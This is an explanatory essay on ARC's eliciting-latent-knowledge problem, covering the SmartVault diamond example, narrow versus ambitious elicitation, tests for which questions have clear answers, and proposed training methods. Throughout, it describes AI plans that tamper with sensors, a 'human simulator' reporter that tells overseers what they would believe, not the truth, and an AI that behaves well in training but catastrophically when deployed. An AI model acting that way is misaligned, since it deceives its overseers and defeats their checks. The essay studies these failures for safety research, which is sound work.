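# Narrow Elicitation of Latent Knowledge and Whether It Is Enough for Safety

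## The argument that clear questions are enough

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things that no person can check. The knowledge is "latent" because the model computes it internally and uses it to predict or act, whether or not it ever states it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to keep very capable AI systems acting as people intend.

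Most of their long report is about how hard it is to get honest answers from an AI. An appendix adds that an AI may not need to answer every question honestly. It may be enough for the AI to answer honestly when a question already makes sense to people and has a clear answer, because the questions that matter in a future worth having are of that kind. If so, a fairly modest advance would do a great deal for safety.

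### A diamond in a vault

ARC explains the problem with a toy example. The owner of a diamond keeps it in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. She can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery can act in too many combinations for her to control, so she builds an AI to run it.

This AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. Its planner searches through many such sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good. To define what looks good, people rate forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A plan that shuts a door is easy to follow, but many plans found by a strong search are not, and people can judge those only by the footage at the end.

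But the footage can show a diamond when the real one is gone. A plan may end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post about the report, gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. This can work even if the AI is not fooled, because people rate the footage as good, and training on their ratings rewards the AI for letting the thief leave. A planner might also find the photograph trick on its own.

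More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but don't want to depend on them. This is partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat every camera, and partly because something has already gone wrong if the owner must keep buying sensors to protect her diamond from her own security system. A guard who goes in to look is another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

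To forecast that the screen will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one, the predictor must account for the photograph somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output on the same network, and training it to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state.

### Two reporters

In the more detailed version of the set-up, the predictor works in two stages. It first uses the footage so far and the planned actions to compute a probability distribution, p(z | before, action), over an internal description z of what is going on. It then uses z to compute the footage to come, p(after | z). The reporter receives a question and z, and could use them in two very different ways.

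A direct translator answers according to what z implies. If z includes a thief, an empty pedestal and a photograph on the lens, it answers no to "Is the diamond in the room?" A human simulator answers yes, because it uses the same z only to work out what the footage will show and then answers as a person who had seen that footage would. The two agree whenever a person watching can tell what happened, so training on such cases may produce either of them.

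Translation would be trivial if the predictor represented the world as people do, but it may not. Suppose the owner thinks of the diamond's location as one of a few possibilities (in the vault, in a robber's pack, out of the country), while the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space. The translator can then search the record for the diamond and check which possibility its position falls under. If the record lists only atoms, or something stranger, it has no entry for "diamond", and the translation could become very complicated. This difference between the concepts an AI uses to model the world and the ones people use is called an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues think a neat mismatch between atoms and objects is not very likely. They worry more about a model whose inner workings match nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

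### What makes a question narrow

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, states the goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Narrow elicitation aims for nothing more, so it excludes questions whose right answer is ambiguous or unknown to the model.

The people asking the question must already understand it, without the AI having to teach them a new concept first. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is one such question.

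The answer must also be unambiguous in the situation at hand. Christiano and colleagues give a pair of robberies to show where this bites. In one, a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real stone. In the other, somebody replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. Both might escape notice, but only the quick swap is a central example of theft. The slow one is a border case, where the human concept neither plainly applies nor plainly fails to, and a reporter that gets it "wrong" has not failed at narrow elicitation. (Chairs, strawberries and the medieval theory of disease raise harder versions of the same puzzle.)

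A question is unambiguous if its answer would be plain to someone who understood what was happening, even if nobody does and nobody can check. In the online discussion that followed ARC's announcement of the report, Mark Xu, who co-wrote it, said that there need be no ambiguity about whether a room contains a diamond, even though nanobots might be filtering everything a person sees. Ramana Kumar, a commenter, doubted that these were two kinds of ambiguity, and asked what was left to be unambiguous about if no possible observation could settle the matter. Paul Christiano replied that one can easily construct toy universes in which the diamond is plainly gone but no sequence of human actions would reveal it. He admitted that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but thought it didn't need one yet to judge proposed training methods, because every method so far failed on cases that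 nobody would dispute. That seems right for judging methods, but the lack of a definition is more of a problem for someone who has to decide in advance which answers to rely on.

Christiano also pointed out that clarity depends on the question being asked, not just on the state of the world, so people can find some questions about a situation clear and others hopeless. He gave the example of two rooms, one ordinary and one where everything has gone strange. Questions about the ordinary room stay easy even if questions about the strange one are hopeless.

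The owner therefore doesn't need to understand how a theft works, as long as she can understand its outcome. Suppose that the planner exploits some fact about transistors, unknown to human physics, which corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The owner could not understand any explanation of this in the time available, but she could still understand that the diamond is gone. Ajeya Cotra made the same point in the discussion: a robber with baffling new technology still leaves behind a room without a diamond, and ARC wanted a solution to cover this case. The AI doesn't have to explain the technology. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as its explanation of events that people have no way to model, provided that it correctly reports whether the diamond is still there.

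The remaining condition is that the model knows the answer. *Is ELK enough?*, a post that grew out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a predictor that fails it. In the post's example, a plan permanently feeds every sensor a perfect simulation of an undisturbed vault. The real diamond then no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor can stop tracking it and reuse the same variable for the simulated diamond. Asked where the diamond is, even a flawless direct translator would report on the simulated one and answer that it is safe. The owner could catch this by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. But the post also describes a plan that builds a second, smarter AI, where the predictor can foresee only that the footage will look fine, not what that AI will do. There the owner would need yet another question, and the worry is that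 the list of such questions has no obvious end.

Commenters objected that an AI cannot scheme with information it does not have. The post's author replied that in ARC's set-up the planner is separate from the predictor, so a plan might rely on facts that the predictor never computes. The author conceded, however, that the examples lose their force if the reporter can also read the planner's internal state. "The model knows" therefore has to cover everything that went into choosing the plan, and a reporter attached only to the predictor may not have access to all of it.

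Ambitious elicitation drops these limits. It would also mean getting honest answers to border cases, questions that need unfamiliar concepts, and questions of value. "How good are the consequences of this plan?" is an ambitious question, and Christiano and colleagues place it far outside the narrow version. Whether some alien form of life matters morally is another, since people may not yet have the concepts to ask it properly. An ambitious reporter could also tell someone that an influence she would disapprove of had shaped her decision. Christiano and colleagues say the methods in their report probably could not be extended that far.

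### The argument in steps

Why might anyone think that the narrow version is enough? Christiano and colleagues compare a good future to the diamond. Protecting people is like protecting the stone: if AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to grow wiser, they can work out for themselves, later, what they want from the future. ARC did not number the steps, but the argument comes apart like this:

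1. The AI answers clear questions honestly.
2. In any good future, whether people are safe and free to grow wiser is a clear question.
3. Harder questions of value can wait for those people to answer them.
4. Answers to clear questions are enough to choose between plans.
5. So nobody needs the AI's answers about border cases.

The argument depends most on step 2, which claims that if the future is good, then it is clear that people are alive and well. This implies that once it becomes hard to say whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. The AI does not have to resolve the difficulty, because whoever chooses the plans can treat "hard to say" much like "no" and pick another plan.

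A clear "yes, they are safe" does not, however, show that the future is good. People could be fed and unhurt while someone gradually talks them into conclusions they would once have rejected. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation cannot detect this and hope to deal with it in some other way. They add that if there is no other way, research may have to turn towards methods that could scale to the ambitious version.

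Xu read premise 2 as requiring the AI to keep questions clear. He thought the world might become strange much faster than people could understand it. For him, the point of clear questions was to give AI systems an incentive to keep people in surroundings they can understand, where they have time to deliberate. On this reading, the argument might hold if the AI keeps the important questions answerable, even if it would fail otherwise.

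The argument's premises need to be judged separately. Premise 1, honest answers to clear questions, requires a way to tell which questions are clear and a training method that yields a direct translator. No such method was known when ARC wrote its report. ARC offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000, though most submissions explored approaches ARC had also considered. ARC suspected from the start that better training data would not be enough and that a solution would have to look inside the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) supports this suspicion with a theorem that no strategy that trains on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not show that such training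 usually fails, and it does not rule out methods that use a model's internal workings.

There may also be an easier way to meet premise 1. An AI might need to answer only one question instead of many, which is whether the ordinary chain of events that makes a room look as it does (its usual causal history) still explains the picture on the screen.

Premise 3, that hard questions can wait, depends on a workable scheme for handing judgements on to people's future selves, and on those selves being trustworthy. Premise 4 depends on the same scheme, which is supposed to turn facts about who is fed and unharmed into a ranking of plans. Premise 4 also requires answers to stay reliable when the planner searches over many plans. An answer that is reliable for a typical plan may be unreliable for the one in a billion that the planner picked because the answer was so favourable.

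Charlie Steiner, another commenter, focused on this last weakness. He accepted a narrow approach that names some judgements at which people are basically competent and elicits the knowledge relevant to them. He objected to assuming that people are competent at every judgement of interest until something goes wrong. He argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model diamonds, and that a search that selects for high-scoring plans will find the cases where this makes a difference. His objection allows that some questions are clear, but it makes it riskier to assume that a particular question is clear without checking.

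### How firmly ARC held it

Christiano and colleagues saw "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely, but they did not prove this or put a number on it. The percentages in their report are for other claims. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to the elicitation problem exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. They also warned that their scheme for choosing plans, which is meant to show how narrow answers could guide a powerful AI, is neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable.

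"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also gives a reason to work on the narrow problem that does not depend on the sufficiency argument. It argues that the narrow problem would be the sensible place to start even if the ambitious one also had to be solved, and it advises most readers to take that as their motivation. This is good advice for a researcher, because methods that report a missing diamond as present are not ready for disputes about whether a diamond whose atoms have been slowly replaced is still the same diamond. The stronger claim, that narrow elicitation is enough, would also let researchers stop there, since they would not have to reject a method just because it cannot handle border cases.

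In the body of the report, the claim is only that narrow answers may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. Training a system to pursue that goal is a separate problem. Christiano and colleagues say that their procedure, even if carried out perfectly, could produce an AI that behaves well during training and catastrophically once deployed. They hope the techniques that make a reporter honest would also help prevent this. Anyone who quotes the appendix as saying that honest answers to easy questions make AI safe leaves out that the conclusion also depends on this hope.

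Christiano has put the claim more mildly elsewhere. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* announced a talk by him for a speaker series at Harvard and MIT. According to the abstract, eliciting knowledge in only the most straightforward cases "would go much of the way" towards safe deployment. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, posted to the AI Alignment Forum in November 2022, Christiano (2022) described a new approach that he and Xu were pursuing. He still wanted to tell a diamond that actually stays in the vault from one that merely appears to.

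## Deciding which questions have clear answers

Anyone who means to rely on an AI's answers to clear questions has to sort the clear ones from the rest. ARC never wrote a test for this, but Christiano and colleagues did list what makes a wrong answer indefensible, because their research method needs such a list. In that method, a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where the training fails. The breaker wins only if nobody could defend the reporter's wrong answer, so the list also describes what makes a question clear. The list is less useful to the diamond's owner, because she has to deal with whatever her AI's plans bring about and can't pick a single good case as the breaker can.

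### What a decisive case needs

To have a clear answer, a question has to be about something "out there" in the world, and its meaning has to be straightforward both in the situation at hand and in the relevant training examples. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies. Christiano and colleagues contrast such questions with claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

The rival answers also have to be far apart. When the answer is a number, the gap between right and wrong answers must be large compared with how uncertain the number is and how loosely people define it. If the question is how many people are in a stadium, people can reasonably disagree about whether to count a man standing in the doorway, so answering 40,001 when the count was 40,000 wouldn't show that a reporter was dishonest, but answering zero would.

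For a question to have a clear answer, the thing it asks about must have observable effects that people roughly understand. A diamond, for example, sparkles, stays where somebody put it and shows up on camera. The question is still clear if things that nobody understands also affect the camera. The model must also understand how people use the words. Christiano and colleagues consider this condition met if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms. If a model can predict what people say about fakes, photographs and diamonds in robbers' pockets, a wrong answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" can't be the result of misunderstanding the words.

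The remaining conditions concern whether the model had latent knowledge that the reporter's answer was false. Whether the diamond is there has to matter for the model's training task, which here is predicting footage. Some feature of the model's computation has to track whether the diamond is there, and this tracking has to improve the model's predictions. In the case in question, that feature has to make the model's prediction score better in the actual world than it would in a world where the reporter's false answer was true.

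An example with dominoes shows why the wording of that last condition matters. *ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) considers Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, on which someone knows a thing only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a predictor sees a person push the first domino and forecasts that the last one will fall. If a hand had reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still have forecast a fall, because it had seen only the push. So if "had it been false" means that somebody intervened, the predictor did not know that the domino would fall, which seems wrong. Demski would use conditional probabilities instead of imagined interventions. ARC's wording avoids the problem differently, because it depends only on how the forecast scores. A forecast of a fall scores well if the domino falls and badly if a hand holds it up, so the predictor meets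 the condition.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that any of these conditions is necessary, and they rely on people to judge each case until someone solves the problem. Under their formal goal, a reporter fails if it gives an answer while unambiguously "knowing" that another answer is better. In a border case neither answer is unambiguously better, so the reporter may give either.

### Unclear, unknown and uncheckable

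A question is clear if knowing all the facts would be enough to answer it, even if nobody can learn those facts. A person may be unable to say whether there is a strawberry on a plate because the kitchen door is shut. Her question is clear, because she only lacks a fact that she could get by opening the door. It would still be clear if she had no way to get the fact, as with Xu's nanobots. The question is unclear only if she could have a complete list of the atoms on the plate and still hesitate over what "strawberry" means. This might happen if an AI assembled the object an hour ago and nobody ever decided whether the word covers such things.

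Kumar doubted this separation in the discussion under ARC's announcement, but qualified his doubt in the same comment. He noted that nobody observes passively, because observing means intervening in the world, for instance by deciding which sensor to read. So it matters which interventions "any set of observations" includes. People can find out about the diamond if they may disable the nanobots first, but some observations will be out of reach if they may use only the interventions available to them.

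The qualification undermines most of the objection. If people may do anything to check for the diamond, then it could always be checked. If they may do only what they are able to, then their limited abilities prevent them from checking, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "diamond".

A diamond that no one can check for still satisfies ARC's rule that the thing being asked about must have observable effects, if the rule is about what diamonds ordinarily do. People know what the question means because diamonds have affected what they saw many times, and the question keeps that meaning in a room where someone has blocked every such effect.

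Xu's defence depends on there being no ambiguity about whether a diamond is present, which he suggested thinking of as an empirical claim about diamonds. He wanted an AI that could report whether one was present however alien the world became, and he denied that strange worlds would call for "further judgement, deliberation, and understanding" before that question had an answer. He used "knowing what is really going on" to mean roughly the answer people would give if the sensors were working as intended, not one that required a long education. But similar claims about strawberries or happiness may be false, so someone has to check for each new concept.

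Christiano tied clarity to the question, and not just to the state of the world, partly because people never know the full state. Their predictions of what will follow from a state are nearly always much worse than the predictor's, even after ordinary actions, so prediction is a poor test of whether they understand it. He thought a translation from the predictor's terms into human ones would still cover most weird states, but would leave out things that matter for prediction, which people would experience as noise, "perhaps very surprising noise". The parts it keeps can still be definite. For example, something in the world normally leads people to say that the diamond is sitting there and to expect a still picture of it on camera, and sometimes it is unambiguous whether that thing happened.

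Christiano admitted that his example of an ordinary room beside a crazy one was too tidy, because in reality the normal and the strange would be much more mixed up. This is a problem because the owner then can't just separate out the ordinary part of the world and ask about that.

The full-story test also has a difficulty, because somebody has to tell the imaginary person the story in some vocabulary. Demski distrusts a similar figure in philosophy, the "radical interpreter", who knows every fact needed to work out what a language means. Any formal version would have to specify what form "every fact" takes, and the theory of meaning would then rest on an assumption about what reality is like. He prefers to imagine one limited agent judging another's beliefs by its own. The full-story test therefore works best when people could understand the relevant part of the story in terms they already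 have, as they easily could with "A thief took it, and the camera is showing a photograph."

### Changing the question

To decide whether a question has a clear answer, one first identifies the thing it is about and how that thing usually affects what people see. One then imagines telling the full story to people who already understand the question. If they would all give the same answer, the question is clear in that situation, even if nobody ever tells them the story. If they would still disagree, one can try a different question. Christiano and colleagues nearly always change the question in the same way.

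They imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, working for people who think in terms of solid objects that persist. One of these people asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI's model may contain no single lasting object, but the AI ought to answer yes, because she uses the idea of "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the chair at 7:05. Now suppose someone replaced the chair at 7:05 with another chosen to look like it. That choice would explain the resemblance, so it would be plainly wrong to say that it is the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

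Suppose instead that someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People could argue about whether it was still the same chair, but something clearly happened to it.

Supervaluationism, a theory of vague language, makes the difference precise. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague expressions precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The same chair" might mean "made of the same matter" or "connected to the earlier chair by gradual change". The lookalike fits neither meaning, so it is not the same chair. The chair rebuilt in pieces fits only the second, so the statement that it is the same chair is neither true nor false. But "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false on both meanings, so asking what caused the resemblance replaces an unclear question with a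 clear one.

The same approach applies to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people replace its parts over many years. The ship looks the same because people tend to choose replacement parts that resemble the old ones. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to be able to distinguish this explanation from others, such as coincidence, but they don't much care whether the ship is still the same one.

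The same pattern holds for a diamond whose atoms somebody replaces one by one. The question "Is it the same diamond?" has no clear answer, but "Does it look the same because nothing has happened to it?" does, and the answer is no. That answer depends on the object being a diamond. A human body constantly exchanges atoms with its surroundings as part of how a person normally stays the same from year to year, but a diamond doesn't normally stay the same by having its carbon replaced.

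The same approach applies to the most important case. Suppose powerful AI is at work in the world and people look safe on camera. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other explanations for the same footage. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera's light detectors may have failed. The camera may be pointing at a moving picture of a person, at an automaton, or at an actor trained to look happy. It may also show the original person, with tiny computers controlling some of her neurons. The basic requirement is to tell the ordinary explanation from all of these. Whether anyone can detect the difference inside a model is a separate problem.

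In each of these alternatives, somebody had to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture can show almost anything, so it will show people going about their business only if someone tried hard to make it do so. A brain under outside control could produce a much wider range of behaviour than its owner ever would, and the behaviour looks normal only because whoever controls the brain is imitating her. This is a good reason to prefer questions about causes. There is no obvious place to draw a line in an imagined series of part-machine people running from a human being to a perfect automaton, but it is much easier to say whether somebody engineered the likeness to a human.

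Sometimes the questioner has to switch to a clearer question more than once. Suppose someone has asked an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to answer "Is that really a strawberry?" correctly, because it is far from clear which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry. But the questioner can ask why the object is like a strawberry. The usual reason is that somebody picked it from a strawberry plant. If the AI made it by a process completely alien to humans, the best explanation in human terms might be that the atoms came together at random, or that something beyond human understanding happened.

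"Strawberry plant" is also a loose term, since the AI might have built a plant from scratch with the correct DNA. So one asks whether the plant grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry plant, then asks the same about that earlier plant, and continues back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange in the world and was clearly a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues hope to use a similar process to reach a firm verdict on whether human reflection is working correctly. They contrast this with teaching a system to recognise which patterns of atoms are strawberries.

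The chain of questions is strict because it tests where a thing came from. A manufactured strawberry would fail even if it were indistinguishable from a picked one. That is a sensible test for spotting tampering, but it would be a poor way to decide what is valuable, since good things of a new kind would fail it too.

### When people have no usual reason

Asking for the usual reason works only where people have one. Christiano and colleagues imagine Alice asking Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10. Bob says 7, and nobody expects an explanation beyond randomness, but tiny machines in his brain made him say it by influencing the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would still accept "randomness" as the answer, because people already treat many facts about the chemistry of neurons that they don't understand as noise, and the chemistry of the tiny machines can be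 treated the same way.

Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. This time she has an explanation, which is that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. That explanation corresponds to a real mechanism in Bob's brain for recalling facts, even if nobody knows how it works. If someone had replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and manipulates his neurons to make him say it, it would be plainly false that Bob said "Paris" because he learned the answer in school.

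The verdicts differ because Alice can explain one answer but not the other. A neuroscientist with a good theory of how people pick "random" numbers might also have a clear question about the 7. So clarity depends on who is asking as well as on the question and the situation. Narrow elicitation can therefore miss tampering that affects only what people attribute to chance.

People's usual explanation for something may also be false. In another of ARC's examples, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people in charge blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and people's only explanation for such clusters is miasma, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because people have been using the word for whatever really causes these clusters. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the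 pattern of illness is the same. They describe these answers as what they would intuitively want, with fuzzy boundaries. They would never accept a case about miasma as proof that a method had failed, because the human theory is too poor to yield unambiguous statements.

It is easy to find cases where it's unclear whether "miasma" applies. Suppose a faulty stove fills a room with carbon monoxide and ten guests fall ill. The air was bad, but the cause was nothing like the one behind other outbreaks, and miasma theory gives no guidance on which of these matters more. Some of the concepts people now use to describe a good life may turn out to be more like "miasma" than like "diamond". "Alive" seems fairly clear. "Happy" is less so, although the sufficiency argument depends on both being clear in any good future.

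### Border cases of "the usual reason"

Changing the question helps only if the new one is clearer. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect that the new one will have border cases too. He argued that terms for material things are "non-exhaustive" because nobody can foresee every condition in which people will need to use them. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, he concludes that "There will always remain a margin of uncertainty." His examples include radioactive gold and a gigantic cat. People use "cat" every day without difficulty, but they might not know what to say if a cat grew to the size of a house. Waismann called this feature of words open texture, and described it as something like the possibility of vagueness. More accurate rules can remove vagueness that people have already noticed, but no set of rules can cover every unforeseen case.

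Waismann used open texture to explain why nobody can conclusively verify a statement about a material object, which mixes what words mean with what people can find out. Hanoch Ben-Yami, who traces open texture back to Wittgenstein's work, criticises Waismann for not distinguishing the two satisfactorily. Kumar and Xu disagreed about the same point. Only the part about meaning matters for deciding which questions have clear answers, but it is enough to rule out a complete list of questions that will be clear whatever happens.

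The phrase "for the usual reason" also has borderline cases. Suppose a strawberry grew on a plant from ordinary seed, but an AI had edited one of the plant's genes. Or suppose Bob did learn about Paris in school, then had a stroke, and now recalls it with the help of an implant. There is even an everyday case similar to the actors on ARC's list, since a shop assistant who smiles at customers because her employer requires it may or may not also be happy. In each case the usual explanation holds in part, and people who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether it holds well enough.

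The boundary between clear and borderline cases is also vague. If the AI edits the strawberry's genes one at a time until almost nothing of the original is left, the usual story more or less holds after the first edit but not after thousands. No particular edit separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones, so some cases are borderline cases of "borderline". Supervaluationism doesn't remove the difficulty, because it relies on "reasonable" ways of making a word precise, and "reasonable" is vague too.

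The requirement that the model "knows" the answer also has borderline cases. Demski considers a reporter that gives the answers people would reach if they reasoned perfectly about the complete record of the predictor's computation. He calls the proposal "a bit absurd", because it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out. But he thinks any counterexample would have to be "philosophically borderline". In such a case, the predictor would "know" something useful, but there would be no argument that this "knowledge" tracked the truth.

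Changing the question still helps. Wherever technology produces new kinds of things, including harmless ones, it can be unclear what a thing is. Whether it came about in the usual way is unclear mainly when somebody has interfered a little, and a diamond's owner would want to know about that anyway. She doesn't need a sharp line as long as she can avoid plans that lead anywhere near the unclear cases, but Charlie Steiner's objection implies that a strong search over plans may favor plans that lead to them.

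A harder problem is that the owner often can't tell by looking which situation she is in. In ARC's outline for training a reporter, a person sees the footage and the planned actions, then asks a question she thinks has an unambiguous answer. But whether it has one depends on what is really happening. To someone watching an apparently undisturbed diamond, "Is it the same diamond?" seems clear even while somebody is exchanging its atoms. The question about causes can help. If the owner first asks whether the room looks as it does for the usual reasons and gets an honest, definite yes, she has grounds for treating her ordinary questions about the room as clear. Otherwise, she shouldn't assume that they are.

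### The cases side by side

The verdicts below follow Christiano and colleagues, except for the answer about why the slowly replaced diamond looks unchanged, which extends their reasoning about the chair.

| Question | Situation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the room? | A thief has swapped it for a convincing fake | Clear: no | A central example of theft, even if no camera shows it |
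| Is it the same diamond? | Someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years | Unclear | The full story would not end the argument |
| Does the diamond look the same because nothing has happened to it? | As above | Clear: no | Someone supplied new atoms |
| Is it the same chair as a minute ago? | Nobody has touched it | Clear: yes | This explains why it looks the same, whatever terms the AI uses |
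| Is it the same chair? | Someone replaced it piece by piece within a minute | Unclear | Reasonable meanings of "same" disagree |
| Does the chair look the same because nothing has happened to it? | Someone replaced it, whole or piece by piece | Clear: no | Someone made or chose it to look the same |
| Is it the same ship? | People have replaced its parts over many years | Unclear, and unimportant | What matters is why it looks the same: people chose similar parts |
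| Was miasma present? | Ten guests catch flu at a party | Outside the narrow problem; "yes" preferred | The usual cause of such clusters was at work |
| Was miasma present? | Someone poisoned ten guests | Outside the narrow problem; "no" preferred | The cluster only resembles the usual kind |
| Is that really a strawberry? | An AI built it from scratch | Unclear | Nobody has settled which patterns of atoms count |
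| Did it come from a strawberry plant with the usual ancestry? | An AI built it from scratch | Clear: no | The chain does not lead back to a plant older than the AI's interference |
| Why did Bob say 7? | Tiny machines influenced a neuron | "Randomness" is acceptable | People have no further explanation that could be false |
| Did Bob say "Paris" because he learned it in school? | A machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts | Clear: no | People have an explanation, and it is false here |

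## Training a model to answer clear questions honestly

Asking only clear questions removes any dispute about the right answer, but a model can still answer them dishonestly. People need a reporter for cases they can't judge, and they can't train it on those cases.

### The obvious method

Christiano and colleagues begin with the approach most engineers would try first. They let a weak AI run the SmartVault, so that people can tell what happened from the footage and the list of actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with a camera, but so clumsily that people always notice. People answer questions about these cases, and the researchers train the reporter until its answers match. They then let a strong AI run the vault and hope that the reporter stays honest about plans that people can't follow.

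This training could produce an honest reporter. The predictor has to model what is happening to forecast the footage, so translating that model into words may be the easiest way to answer. But a human simulator would also match every label, so gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, could produce either kind of reporter.

Suppose the training set holds 10,000 cases, all correctly labelled. The direct translator and the human simulator both score 10,000. Now suppose we add ten cases in which the tampering fooled the labeller, who wrote that the diamond was there when it was gone. The human simulator makes the same mistakes and scores 10,010 out of 10,010. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, so its score stays at 10,000. Training that goes by the score will therefore favour the human simulator, even though the direct translator is right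 about the vault every time. Checking the labels more carefully would only make the two scores equal again.

For training to favour the translator, the data must include cases where the labeller knows the diamond is gone but a person watching the footage would not. If ten such cases were added to the original 10,000, the translator would answer 10,010 correctly and the simulator 10,000. ARC's first remedies are ways to produce such cases.

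### Better-informed labellers

A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues, and then label the footage. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

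A different bad reporter gives the right answer. It imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws, or comes as close to that as its computing power allows. It agrees with the operator whenever the predictor has recognised her trick, and when the predictor has missed the trick, an honest reporter would be wrong too, so the two reporters again score equally. But the imitated observer still thinks in human terms, and would miss an attack that exploits physics nobody knows.

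People could learn the missing physics. ARC considers using AI assistants to speed up research and explain the results, and assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent. It objects that a model may learn something through gradient descent with far less computation than any process that leaves people understanding it. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, and within that limit, the explanations may not cover everything the predictor has learned.

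The most speculative remedy, imitative generalization, skips the research and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best, then has them adopt it. They can go on labelling if the new picture keeps the familiar concepts and adds some physics, but if it lacks concepts such as "diamond" or "robber", they will predict very well and be unable to label anything except the footage itself, which is ontology mismatch again. ARC compares this to aliens handing people the code that runs their universe. People might eventually work out how the variables in the code correspond to ordinary objects, and recognize the correct answer as soon as they found it, but ARC could not describe how they would confirm the correspondence for every possible model.

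### Penalties on the dishonest reporter

Differences in how two reporters work might separate them when the labels can't. Training can minimise the sum of the reporter's errors and a penalty on some feature that the human simulator should have more of. If neither reporter makes errors, training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

With a large enough predictor, penalizing complexity favors a reporter that simulates a human over one that translates what the predictor knows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but the size of that model is fixed. The translator only needs to know how human concepts show up in the predictor, but this gets more complicated as the predictor models the world in finer detail. To count the people in a room, a translator may have to work through rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, and each layer makes it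 longer. ARC also considered training a separate reporter for one precise question, which is about as narrow as elicitation can get, and the same counterexample applied.

A penalty on computation time is more promising. A human simulator must reason from the footage to an answer, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The translator loses this advantage if human reasoning can handle the training cases with a modest, fixed amount of computation, because the translator may have to search a predictor with, say, 10 trillion variables. Harder cases don't automatically help, since neither reporter could decode something like an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

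The two reporters also read different parts of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can read the diamond's position earlier. ARC therefore considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen rips on camera.

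This fails against a more careful robber, who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. Once the predictor has computed that the camera will be rigged, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter can then save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors reporters that use it.

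The last of ARC's main remedies compares answers across cases. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering shows on camera in only one, a reporter that reports tampering only in that one looks suspicious. Training then penalizes inconsistency, so a bad reporter has to find a set of answers that passes every check people can apply. ARC suspects that such a set always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It also suspects that finding one could take little computation, since the difficulty depends mostly on how people reason and not on how large the predictor is. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight".

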